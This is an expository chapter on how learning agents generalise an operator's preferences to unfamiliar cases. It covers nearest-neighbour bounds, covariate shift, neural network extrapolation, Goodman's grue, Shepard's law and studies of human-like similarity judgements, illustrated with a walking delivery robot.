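The error bound is useful only if some known case lies close to the new one, and ensuring this takes many more known cases as the number of measurements grows. Suppose utility depends on one measurement between 0 and 1. If we divide that range into ten intervals of length 0.1, a known case in each guarantees a neighbour within 0.1. Dividing each measurement's range the same way gives 100 cells for two measurements and 100 million for eight, and each cell needs a known case.

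PATERN's representation space has eight dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals of length 0.1 would give 100 million cells. Even at a hundred readings a second, PATERN's two hours of training data would contain only 720,000 readings, leaving more than 99% of the cells empty. Two readings in the same cell could also be up to 0.28 apart, the distance between its opposite corners.

When there are many dimensions, adding known cases only slowly reduces the distance from a new observation to the nearest one. If *n* known cases fill the space evenly, this distance is typically proportional to *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Halving it takes twice as many cases in one dimension and 256 times as many in eight.

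Other methods face a version of the same problem. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) considers neural networks that approximate a curved function by joining flat pieces. Keeping the error below *ε* in *d* dimensions takes on the order of *ε*<sup>−*d*/2</sup> pieces. In eight dimensions, an error of 0.1 requires about 10,000 pieces, far fewer than 100 million, but an error of 0.01 requires about 100 million.

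The usual reply is that real data rarely fill the whole space. If a walking robot's readings vary mainly in bumpiness and softness, they lie near a two-dimensional surface inside the eight-dimensional space, and 100 cells could cover them. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that neural networks' internal representations of their training data often occupy low-dimensional subspaces. Viel proves that the error of nearest-neighbour estimates depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which describes how fast the number of nearby cases grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many cases, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. The method works even when the intrinsic dimension is unknown.

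The data needn't lie exactly on such a surface. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, analyse new cases that lie only near a smooth surface within the known data. The achievable accuracy depends on how many dimensions the surface has and how far the new cases are from it.

This reply is convincing for new cases that lie on or near the same surface as the known cases, but much weaker for the unfamiliar cases that make generalisation hard. If a robot has only walked on dry ground, its readings may vary in bumpiness and softness, and ice adds a new dimension, slipperiness. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs fall outside the network's low-dimensional subspaces more than training inputs do. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that labels for the known cases are of almost no use if the new cases fill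 more dimensions than the known ones.

### Known cases in the wrong places

A large collection of known cases may still have gaps where the agent most needs examples. Statisticians study this as covariate shift, the change of inputs described earlier. The known cases come from a source distribution *P*, such as a campus with a lot of concrete, and the new cases from a target distribution *Q*, such as a suburb with a lot of gravel. The operator's opinion of gravel is the same in both places.

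Zamolodtchikov and Hang point out that if the two distributions don't overlap at all, the error stays above a fixed level however many known cases the source provides. For example, more readings from concrete would not help a robot value ice.

Partial overlap is more common, and Kpotufe and Martinet measure it with a number called the transfer exponent, *γ*. Draw a ball *B*(*x*, *r*) of radius *r* around a new case *x*. Let *P*(*B*) be the share of source cases that fall inside the ball and *Q*(*B*) the share of target cases. The transfer exponent is the smallest *γ* for which some positive constant *C* satisfies

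$$P(B(x,r)) \;\ge\; C \cdot Q(B(x,r)) \cdot \left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

for essentially every target case and every radius up to Δ, the diameter of the whole space. If *γ* = 0, the source cases keep up with the target cases however small the ball. If *γ* = 2, shrinking the ball to a tenth of its radius may cut the source's relative coverage to a hundredth. The paper's examples range from complete coverage to none:

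| How the source and target cases relate | *γ* |
|---|---:|
| Target cases are nowhere more than a fixed multiple as common as source cases | 0 |
| Source cases thin out towards some point, in proportion to (distance)<sup>*a*</sup>, and target cases do not | *a* |
| Target cases fill *d*<sub>Q</sub> dimensions and source cases fill a larger number, *d*<sub>P</sub> | *d*<sub>P</sub> − *d*<sub>Q</sub> |
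| Some target cases lie where there are no source cases | ∞ |

The exponent can change when the training and deployment conditions are swapped. A robot trained at all hours and used only at noon has neighbours in its training data for everything it sees. If it is trained only at noon and used at all hours, it may have none for much of the day.

The exponent *γ* determines how fast errors fall as source cases accumulate. Excess error is how much more often the method errs than the best possible classifier. With yes-or-no labels, a Lipschitz condition, target cases that fill two dimensions and no further assumption about noise, it falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/(4+*γ*)</sup>, where *n* is the number of source cases. Halving it takes 16 times as much data when *γ* = 0 and 256 times as much when *γ* = 4.

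Kpotufe and Martinet prove that a *k*-neighbour rule with a suitable *k* achieves this rate. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate across all problems of this kind, even if it knows exactly how the source and target cases are distributed. Statisticians call such a best worst-case guarantee minimax. So if an agent can assume only that the operator's preferences are smooth, a cleverer algorithm offers little beyond nearest neighbours, and improvement has to come from better data or stronger assumptions.

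Target labels are far more useful than source labels when coverage is poor. In the same example, 10,000 source labels are about as useful as 100 target labels when *γ* = 4, and about as useful as 10,000 when *γ* = 0. A few answers from the operator about the new terrain are therefore very useful when coverage is poor. Guarantees for agents that can ask the operator questions build on other results.

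Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to cases that can lie arbitrarily far out, where the transfer exponent is often infinite. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces it with a transfer function,

$$\mathcal{T}(P, Q, \gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\bigl[p(X)^{-\gamma}\bigr]$$

where *p*(*X*) is the density of source cases at *X* and the average runs over target cases. The average is large when many target cases land where source cases are thin. The important quantity is *γ*\*, the value of *γ* at which the average becomes infinite. Here, unlike with the transfer exponent, a larger number means better coverage.

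With *n* source labels and no target labels, the average squared error falls like *n*<sup>−min(*γ*\*, *r*)</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors. Here *r* = 2*β*/(2*β* + *d*), where *β* measures the smoothness of the utility function. It is 1 under the Lipschitz condition and lower for rougher functions. In one dimension (*d* = 1), the Lipschitz condition gives *r* = 2/3. Suppose source cases thin out exponentially, three times as fast as target cases, so that *γ*\* = 1/3. Coverage then limits the rate. The error falls like *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>, and halving it takes eight times the data, compared with just under three times at *n*<sup>−2/3</sup>. A rougher utility function with *β* = 1/2 would have the same rate, since its *r* of 1/2 is still above 1/3.

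That analysis covers only Lipschitz functions, which leaves open whether estimates would be better for much smoother functions. Viel considers functions with any number of bounded derivatives and proves that extra smoothness "cannot compensate for a poor transfer exponent". Even a smooth function can change a lot across a wide gap. The result concerns estimates of the average over all target cases, but an estimator that was accurate on nearly every target case would also get the average right, so poor coverage must make individual predictions less accurate too.

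These guarantees concern error averaged over target cases, so they don't rule out rare disasters. A robot could meet them and still badly misjudge the one pond in the suburb.

Coverage also depends on how the agent represents its cases. Daytime and night-time photographs may hardly overlap, but PATERN matches surfaces by how they feel, and in that representation the known cases do cover the new ones.

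### Whether neural networks extrapolate in the same way

Until the robot has walked on new ground, PATERN relies on a neural network's score for the camera image, so the robot's first choice depends on how that network extrapolates.

In the theoretical limit of infinite width and depth, neural networks can behave exactly like nearest-neighbour classifiers. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) shows that this depends on the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to its input. With (*x*² − 1)/√2, the network gives each new case the label of its nearest training case. With the popular ReLU function, max(0, *x*), it gives every new case the most common training label. Two well-known studies of real, finite networks found behaviour that differed from both of these.

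Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines outside their training range. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and observed it in networks of many sizes, whose predictions became almost perfectly linear soon after leaving that range. If such a network has learned that utility falls steadily from 3 on smooth ground to 1 at a bumpiness of 2, the highest in its training data, it would predict −1 at a bumpiness of 4. The nearest-neighbour rule would still return 1.

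The network is right if the trend continues. Xu and colleagues proved that, with enough training data covering every direction, the network learns a linear function correctly everywhere. It goes wrong on most curved functions, and its errors have no upper limit. If training showed that softer ground was better, the network would give ever higher utilities to softer ground, including quicksand. An agent that searches hard would find such inflated scores, which the nearest-neighbour rule can't produce.

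Three years later, Kang and colleagues reported that networks drift towards a constant answer as their inputs become less familiar. They tested image and text models on eight datasets with three kinds of training loss. The constant was usually close to the best single answer a network could give without looking at the input. For a network trained with squared error on equal numbers of cases with utilities 3, 2 and 1, that answer is 2, so very strange ground would score about the same as grass. They traced the drift to the network's later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the network's constant terms dominate the output. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

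Engineers can use this drift. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess gets an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain, and a network that drifts towards it abstains more often. Designers of a utility network could choose its training loss to produce a similar default.

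More recent work on layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that very wide ReLU networks without this operation can produce arbitrarily large outputs far from the training data, while a single normalised layer keeps the outputs bounded. In their experiments with small networks, the outputs of the plain version continued the last local trend, while those of the normalised versions quickly levelled off.

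Rocha and colleagues draw the boundary in a similar place. Networks tend to diverge when they have few inputs, no normalisation and no limit on their output. They tend to settle near a constant when they have many inputs or when something in their design bounds the signals. Rocha and colleagues also trained small networks on the function *x*² between −3 and 3 to see what happened beyond that range:

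- A ReLU network continues at roughly its final slope of 6, which would give about 27 at *x* = 6, where the true value is 36.
- A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- A network with GELU units, which are common in language models, grew roughly linearly in both directions. At *x* = 200 it returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

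A nearest-neighbour rule trained on the same data would return 9 everywhere outside the range. None of these methods recovers the curve. Rocha and colleagues consider levelling off the more dangerous failure in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an absurd one. The same criticism applies to nearest neighbours, which always return a value from the training data.

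A trained network still generalises from similar cases in one sense. Pedro Domingos proved in 2020 that the prediction of a network trained by gradient descent equals its prediction before training plus a weighted contribution from every training case. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to the randomised training methods that engineers use, though its assumptions exclude ReLU networks. Each training case's contribution depends on the errors the network made on it during training and on its similarity to the new case. Two cases are similar in this sense when the same adjustment to the network's parameters would change both predictions in the same direction. This similarity can therefore differ from how alike the cases look. The contributions can be negative and need not form an average, so a network can return values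 outside the range of its training labels.

Changing how the inputs are represented can sometimes turn extrapolation into interpolation, for both neural networks and nearest-neighbour rules. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the sine function as an example, with training data from −π to π. At 5π/2 the sine is 1, but a nearest-neighbour rule would predict 0, the sine at the nearest training point, π. If each number *x* becomes the point (sin *x*, cos *x*), the number line wraps around a circle that the training data already cover. The point for 5π/2 then coincides with the point for π/2, where the sine is 1. PATERN's frequency summaries of the robot's stride serve the same purpose. In both cases a person had to know that the pattern repeats. A single cycle of training data is equally consistent with a function that repeats and one that doesn't.

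## Which situations count as similar

The sine example depended on somebody choosing suitable coordinates, and every nearest-neighbour method depends on such a choice. Pebble paving may be closest to concrete by feel but to loose rock by colour, so the choice of similarity measure largely determines the answer.

### Why data alone do not fix the measure

One might hope that an agent with enough data could work out the right measure for itself. There is a short argument against this:

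1. To find the nearest known case, an agent needs a similarity measure.
2. A similarity measure has to give some descriptions of the cases more weight than others.
3. The known cases always fit several weightings that disagree about new cases.
4. So the measure must come partly from something other than the known cases.

The nearest-neighbour formula contains the distance *d*, so it requires a measure. The claims about weighting need more support, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman and the physicist Satosi Watanabe provided with two rather odd examples.

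Goodman invented the word "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after *t* would have to be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

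The same trick applies to preferences. Suppose a collector says she likes stone K, which is green. After time *t*, her buying agent examines two new stones and must choose one for her.

| Stone | First examined | Colour | Grue or bleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (known) | before *t* | green | grue |
| G (new) | after *t* | green | bleen |
| B (new) | after *t* | blue | grue |

If the agent measures similarity by colour, G is nearest to K and the agent buys the green stone. If it measures similarity by whether stones are grue or bleen, it buys the blue one. The two measures agree about every stone examined before *t*, so nothing the collector said before then is evidence for one over the other.

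Grue can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so to that person green would be the word whose definition mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two languages are perfectly symmetrical, so no rule about the form of a definition can distinguish words that are suitable for generalizing from words that aren't.

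Robots can have grue-like similarity measures too. All the original PATERN training recordings came from sunny days, so a measure that places night-time grass close to daytime concrete would have fitted them perfectly.

Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem of 1969 shows that if an agent tries to avoid the choice by counting every description equally, any two distinct things come out equally similar. For example, concrete, pebbles and rock can form eight groups: the empty one, three with a single surface, three pairs, and the group of all three. Each group counts as a property that its members share, and two surfaces agree on a property if both have it or both lack it. Concrete and pebbles agree on four of the eight, because both are in the concrete-and-pebbles pair and the group of all three, and neither is in the empty group or the group that contains only rock. Concrete and rock also agree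 on four, and so do pebbles and rock.

A set of *n* objects has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible groups, and any two objects are either both in or both out of exactly half of them. By this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both his duckling example and Goodman's emeralds.

Most of these groups are arbitrary, so it makes sense to give them less weight. Suppose the concrete-and-pebbles pair counts three times and every other group counts once. Concrete and pebbles then agree on 6 points out of 10, while each of the other two pairs of surfaces agrees on 4. This makes concrete and pebbles the most similar pair, but someone had to choose the weights.

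Engineers have a more practical objection. They often choose a measure of similarity by hiding some of the known cases, predicting them from the rest, and keeping the measure that makes the fewest mistakes. This eliminates many bad measures. If the operator had ranked hundreds of surfaces, for example, a measure based on the length of each surface's name would soon fail. But the test can only compare measures on known cases, where green and grue never differ. Data from a robot that had also walked at night would count against the measure that confuses night-time grass with daytime concrete, but not against a similar one that goes wrong only in snow.

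PATERN's measure of similarity includes a human decision. The researchers labelled the training walks by surface, and so decided in advance that two patches of concrete count as similar and that concrete and grass do not.

### What people bring to the comparison

People learn about emeralds without worrying about grue, so they must have some way of choosing between "green" and "grue". Goodman's explanation is that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions, while hardly anyone has used "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, people choose the one whose words are better entrenched.

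This describes how people choose their categories and doesn't prove that the choice is correct, but a description is mostly enough for an agent trying to predict what its operator wants. The collector thinks in terms of green, so her agent should too. Entrenchment is less useful when two ordinary descriptions lead to different predictions. "Soft ground" and "ground that somebody has planted" are both familiar phrases, and a flower bed fits both. Goodman called a hypothesis nonprojectible if the evidence also supports a conflicting hypothesis and neither has the better-entrenched words.

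In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Goodman's former collaborator W. V. Quine proposed that people are born with a sense of similarity, and that natural selection favoured those whose groupings matched real kinds of thing well enough to make good predictions. He thought this sense was imperfect, because colour is striking to people but not very important in physics. His account gives some reason to expect two people to generalise in roughly the same way, but no reason to expect this of a person and a robot, since the robot didn't inherit that sense of similarity. Trained agents have their own habits of generalising, and some favour shape over colour, but these habits may differ from the operator's.

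The psychologist Roger Shepard tried to state the human habit as a law. His universal law of generalisation, published in 1987, gives the probability that someone who has learned a response to one thing will extend it to another:

$$g(d) = e^{-\mu d}$$

where *d* is the distance between the two things in a psychological space and *μ* sets how quickly the probability falls. Psychologists build this space from people's mistakes. If people often confuse two colours or sounds, the two points go close together.

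Shepard and Kannappan explain where the exponential comes from. A learner who finds that something has an important consequence, such as being edible, assumes that it belongs to a region of similar things with the same consequence, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. In one dimension, suppose the region has length *s* and contains the known case, with every position equally likely. The chance that it also contains a case at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. Since the length is unknown, the learner averages over the possible lengths:

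$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty \left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right) p(s)\, ds$$

If the lengths follow the distribution *p*(*s*) = *μ*²*se*<sup>−*μs*</sup>, this average is exactly *e*<sup>−*μd*</sup>. Close cases fall inside nearly all the possible regions, while distant cases fall inside only the largest.

A learner could use the curve to weight known cases by their similarity to a new one. In the earlier example, the pebbles lay at distances 0.4, 1.7 and 2.1 from concrete, grass and rock. With *μ* = 1, these distances give weights of 0.67, 0.18 and 0.12. The weighted average of the three utilities is then about 2.56, compared with 3 for simple copying.

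The evidence for the law is good but mixed. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees followed the law for both distance and direction to a landmark, but Nosofsky (1988) found that a Gaussian curve fitted some of his data on how people identify and categorise things. The Gaussian *e*<sup>−*d*²</sup> is higher than the law's exponential *e*<sup>−*d*</sup> at short distances (0.85 against 0.67 at 0.4) and much lower at long ones (0.01 against 0.12 at 2.1).

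This dispute hardly matters for a nearest-neighbour rule, because both curves fall steadily with distance and the nearest case is the same on both. The rule needs the distances themselves, which researchers applying Shepard's law infer from people's responses. A robot could not use the law alone to work out whether a flower bed is close to a lawn.

The distances also change with the purpose of the comparison. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) gives the example of comparing an apple with an orange. In an orchard, colour is useful to compare because it shows ripeness, but in a customs office, the country of origin matters more because it affects the tax. Similarly, attention in Nosofsky's model can systematically stretch or shrink distances.

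Wu and colleagues add that people's similarity judgements sometimes break the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another through a third can't be shorter than going directly. An operator might say that a flower bed is very like a lawn, because both are soft and green, and very like the neighbour's forecourt, because the robot should keep off both, but that the lawn and the forecourt are nothing alike. If the flower bed is 0.2 from each of them, an ordinary representation space can't place the lawn and the forecourt more than 0.4 apart. The operator is using two different measures of similarity, and the agent needs to identify which one applies.

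### Close in the wrong space

Suppose the lawn is bordered by a bed of tulips that the operator has never mentioned. The robot's feet sink into the bed's soft soil about as far as into turf. In PATERN's proprioceptive space, the readings from the bed might lie 0.3 from the grass cluster, within the limit of 1.0, so PATERN would give the bed grass's utility of 2. If the operator's real utility for trampling tulips is −10, the copied value is 12 too high. The Lipschitz condition could hold only if *L* were at least 40.

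Proprioception is a reasonable way to compare surfaces for some purposes. Sinking, slipping and shaking all strain a robot's joints, so surfaces that produce similar readings should cause similar wear. An operator who cared only about repair bills might treat the lawn and the flower bed as equivalent. But the operator in this example also wants to protect the tulips, and crushing them has little effect on the readings from the robot's legs.

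The camera could have helped, because tulips don't look much like grass. But PATERN gives priority to how terrain feels over how it looks when the two disagree, so even if the camera model had given the tulips a low score, retraining would replace that score with grass's utility. The test for unfamiliar terrain would then stop flagging the bed, and the planner would start routing the robot across tulips it could see from a distance.

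Adding appearance to the similarity measure would separate tulips from turf, but it would also separate sunlit concrete from shaded concrete, which comparing surfaces by feel was meant to prevent. It also wouldn't protect a newly sown seedbed, which looks like bare soil. The measure has to be unaffected by shadows and still separate planted ground from bare soil, but the operator's ranking of three surfaces contains no information about shadows or planting.

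Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, discuss a medical case in which two observations look almost identical. They study agents that learn from a mentor's actions and must avoid irreparable mistakes. Their central assumption, local generalisation, is that

$$|\mu(s, \pi(s)) - \mu(s, \pi(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

where *μ* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *π*(*s*) is what the mentor would do in situation *s*, and *π*(*s′*) is what the mentor would do in another situation, *s′*. In words, copying the mentor's action from a similar situation should be nearly as safe as asking what to do in this one. They point out that without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in their setting.

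Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks, so an agent can normally apply what it learned about one to the other. But if the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, they say this assumption may fail when size is encoded as a single number, and that a better encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the encoding matters. Suppose the mentor leaves a 3 mm spot alone, and leaving any larger spot alone lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 99% to 81%. For a 3.1 mm spot, the loss of 0.18 occurs over a distance of 0.1, so *L* must be at least 1.8. For a 3.001 mm spot, *L* must be at least 180, and this bound grows without limit as the size approaches 3 mm. Adding a second coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones puts every pair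 on opposite sides of the threshold at least 1 apart, so *L* = 0.18 is enough.

But whoever adds the second coordinate must already know about the threshold. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent only needs to know how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant one on which it has consulted the mentor, not the encoding itself or the value of *L*. They argue that this distance is easier to provide, which may be true, since people can often sense that a case is unusual without being able to say why. But the distance still has to come from the good encoding. An agent that measured a 3.1 mm spot as 0.1 from a 3 mm one would consider it familiar and leave it alone.

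### Testing human similarity judgements

If data alone can't supply a full measure of similarity, and people roughly agree on what is similar, an obvious approach is to give the agent people's judgements. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, tested whether this helps.

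They started with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person judged 140 pairs, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions themselves on ten values, also from 0 to 100, with 20 people rating each value. The values included morality, fairness and honesty, and less obviously moral qualities such as popularity and difficulty.

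The learners were kernel-based, which means that they received no description of an action, only a table (the kernel) of how similar it was to every other action. In the kernel regression that the researchers used for the human ratings, the predicted value of a new action is

$$\hat{u}(x') = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x')$$

where *k*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x′*) is the similarity between a known action and the new one, and the weights *α*<sub>*i*</sub> come from training. The similarities stayed fixed throughout, so any difference between two learners came from their tables. Twenty language and text-embedding models each supplied a table. The researchers scored each table by its rank correlation with the human similarity ratings, which they call representational alignment. The scores ran from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the most human-like table differed a good deal from people's judgements.

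Each learner first practised on 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps it chose one of ten options and received a noisy version of the average human rating as its reward. The researchers counted any action with a rating below 50 as bad. The learner then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each model.

The table shows how representational alignment correlated with the learners' average reward and with the number of bad actions they took. If human-like similarity helps, the correlation should be positive for reward and negative for bad actions.

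| Value | Practice: reward | Practice: bad actions | Unseen: reward | Unseen: bad actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
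| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On unseen actions, more human-like similarities were associated with better choices for nine of the ten values. Wynn and colleagues report no statistically significant effect for the tenth, difficulty. They suspect that people disagree about difficulty because it depends on their own abilities, which would make a shared sense of similarity a poor guide to it.

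The results for safe exploration, which means avoiding harmful actions while still learning, are weaker. Average reward during practice rose with alignment for every value, but for morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the better-aligned learners took slightly more bad actions. The researchers found that these learners took more actions rated just below 50 and far fewer rated near zero. That is probably better overall, but it shows how much a count of bad actions depends on the cutoff.

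Correlations across twenty models could have other causes, since a model with more human-like similarities may also be better in other ways. The researchers therefore mixed the human ratings into the embedding models' tables in increasing proportions, and performance improved for all of them. In simulations with invented morality scores, they also corrupted a perfect similarity table by varying amounts. Reward fell as the corruption increased, and beyond a certain point the learners did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity and treats every action separately.

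Their theoretical analysis adds a useful detail about which errors do the most damage. Take two known cases with utilities *y*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub>, let *c* be the similarity of the new case to each of them, let *b* be their similarity to each other, and let every case have similarity 1 to itself. The prediction is then

$$\hat{u} = \frac{c\,(y_0 + y_1)}{1 + b}$$

With utilities of 3 and 2, *c* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the prediction is 2. If the learner wrongly takes *c* to be 0.4, the prediction falls to 1.33, whereas an error of the same size in *b*, making it 0.7, lowers it only to 1.76. The experiments showed the same pattern for morality, where alignment between practised and unseen actions had a correlation of 0.77 with reward on unseen actions, compared with 0.50 for alignment among the practised actions alone. An agent that has never encountered a flower bed therefore needs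 to know how it compares with grass more than how grass compares with concrete, but it has the least evidence about comparisons with unfamiliar things.

As a control, the researchers built a table in which two actions were similar if their descriptions had about the same number of characters. They also trained learners to value text length itself, rescaled from 0 to 100. Bad actions are counted out of 1,000 choices.

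| Similarity table | Value to learn | Practice: reward | Practice: bad actions | Unseen: reward | Unseen: bad actions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human ratings | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human ratings | Text length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

During practice, the human similarity table was much better for predicting morality, while the length table was better for predicting text length, which supports the idea that no measure is best for every purpose. On unseen actions, however, the length table did slightly worse than the human one even at predicting length. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky splits between practised and unseen actions, and say that in further runs the length table usually matched or beat the human one.

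The researchers asked people how similar two actions were without saying in what respect, which makes the study harder to interpret. Some raters may have judged two actions similar because both were wrong. The similarity table would then already contain moral judgements, so it would be less surprising that it helps a learner predict them. This is not a disadvantage for someone building an agent, but it suggests that similarity surveys may partly measure people's values.

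The study also covered a fairly narrow range of actions and people. All 50 actions came from the justice category of one dataset, and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. The researchers averaged the raters' answers, so the results provide little evidence about learning one particular operator's values. When nine large language models chose actions directly from the text, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice, and the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1. Better similarity judgements could do little to help because the models already made so few mistakes.

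### Getting the measure from the operator

The most direct approach is to ask one operator instead of averaging ratings from hundreds of strangers. Rating every pair soon becomes impractical as cases are added, because *n* cases make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The 50 actions made 1,225 pairs, which took 28,000 ratings from 200 people, and 500 actions would make 124,750 pairs.

Andreea Bobu, one of the researchers behind GIFT, and her colleagues introduced a less demanding method called SIRL in 2023. It uses similarity queries, in which a person watches three robot behaviours and picks the two that are most alike. An encoder learns a representation space in which those two are closer to each other than to the third. PATERN trains its encoders in much the same way, but takes its triplets from terrain labels instead of a person's choices. SIRL's encoder can also place behaviours that the person never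 saw, so the robot doesn't need to ask about every combination. The robot learns the representation space first and then uses ordinary preference questions to learn what the person wants in a particular task.

The method relies on people calling two behaviours similar when they match in the ways that matter, even if the robot moves quite differently in each. An operator who sees the robot cross a lawn, cross a flower bed, and walk along the path beside the bed might pair the lawn with the path, because neither route harms the flowers. Enough answers like this would move flower beds away from lawns in the representation space, even if the two feel similar underfoot.

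But the operator might equally pair the lawn with the flower bed because both crossings leave the robot's feet muddy. The method relies on people thinking of the features that will matter later, even though the question doesn't mention any. The examples also have to show those features, because the encoder can't learn to detect flowers if none of the behaviours involves them. And the resulting space gives each pair of behaviours a single distance, although the right distance may depend on the circumstances, as with the apple and the orange.

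Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, deal with changing circumstances directly. In their main example, a robot arm working near a stove should keep its distance when the stove is on, but when it is off, two steps away is as good as ten. The person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more to it when the stove is on.

The robot starts with a list of features, such as distance from the stove or the angle of a cup, each scaled from 0 to 1. For each feature *φ*, it learns a calibrated version, *φ′*(*φ*(*s*), *s*), which depends on both the original feature and the situation *s*. With the stove off, the calibrated distance should be the same everywhere, so situations that differ only in distance from the stove count as identical on that feature.

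To teach a calibrated feature, the person answers contextual feature queries. Each one shows two situations and asks which better respects a single feature, with "equally" as a possible answer. For example, the person might see a full cup right beside a laptop and an empty cup beside a laptop, and say that the empty cup better respects the laptop's need for space. The robot fits the calibrated feature to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice:

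$$P(s_1 \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{\varphi'(s_1)}}{e^{\varphi'(s_1)} + e^{\varphi'(s_2)}}$$

If two situations have calibrated values of 0.9 and 0.2, the model predicts that the person will choose the first about 67% of the time. Once the features are calibrated, the robot learns how to trade them off from the person's answers to ordinary questions about which of two situations they prefer.

The researchers tested this with simulated people in three tasks, in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared it with a method that learns a shared representation from many training preferences and picks up the effects of context only indirectly. After the same number of preparatory queries, their method was up to 15% better at ranking new situations when it had only 5 to 10 preference queries. It needed a tenth as many of these preference queries to reach the same accuracy.

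Those figures come from favourable conditions. The simulated people answered according to the same choice model the robot used, and their true preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, the same form the robot was trying to learn. In the experiment where context affected only one feature, the researchers assumed the person could identify it and spent all 100 preparatory queries on it. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features and the method had to divide 300 queries among them.

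They also ran a study with 12 people, who answered 100 queries about each of two features, the arm's distance from a person while it held a utensil and its distance from a stove. Even after 25 queries, participants thought the calibrated features matched their preferences significantly better than the original ones. Their ratings improved again at 50 queries and then levelled off. The study did not measure how well the robot then performed a task.

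People's preferences also differed. For distance from a person, six participants shared a general preference, and the other six described five variations on it. For distance from the stove, seven shared a preference and five had their own versions. Averaged similarity ratings like those in the study by Wynn and colleagues would obscure these differences.

The method still needs a person to answer its questions and someone to provide a list of features people can understand. The researchers suggest that language models could help write the list. Random queries can also miss important combinations. In the simulations with continuous settings, the robot sometimes failed to learn that a feature stops mattering altogether in some situations, such as when the stove is off.

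For the delivery robot, the list of features is the hardest part. If it included damage to plants, the operator could teach the robot that walking over a flower bed matters more in April, when the seedlings are up, than in January, when the soil is bare. If the list contained only softness, slope and bumpiness, no contextual query would cover damage to the tulips.

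## When a sensor signal and what people want come apart

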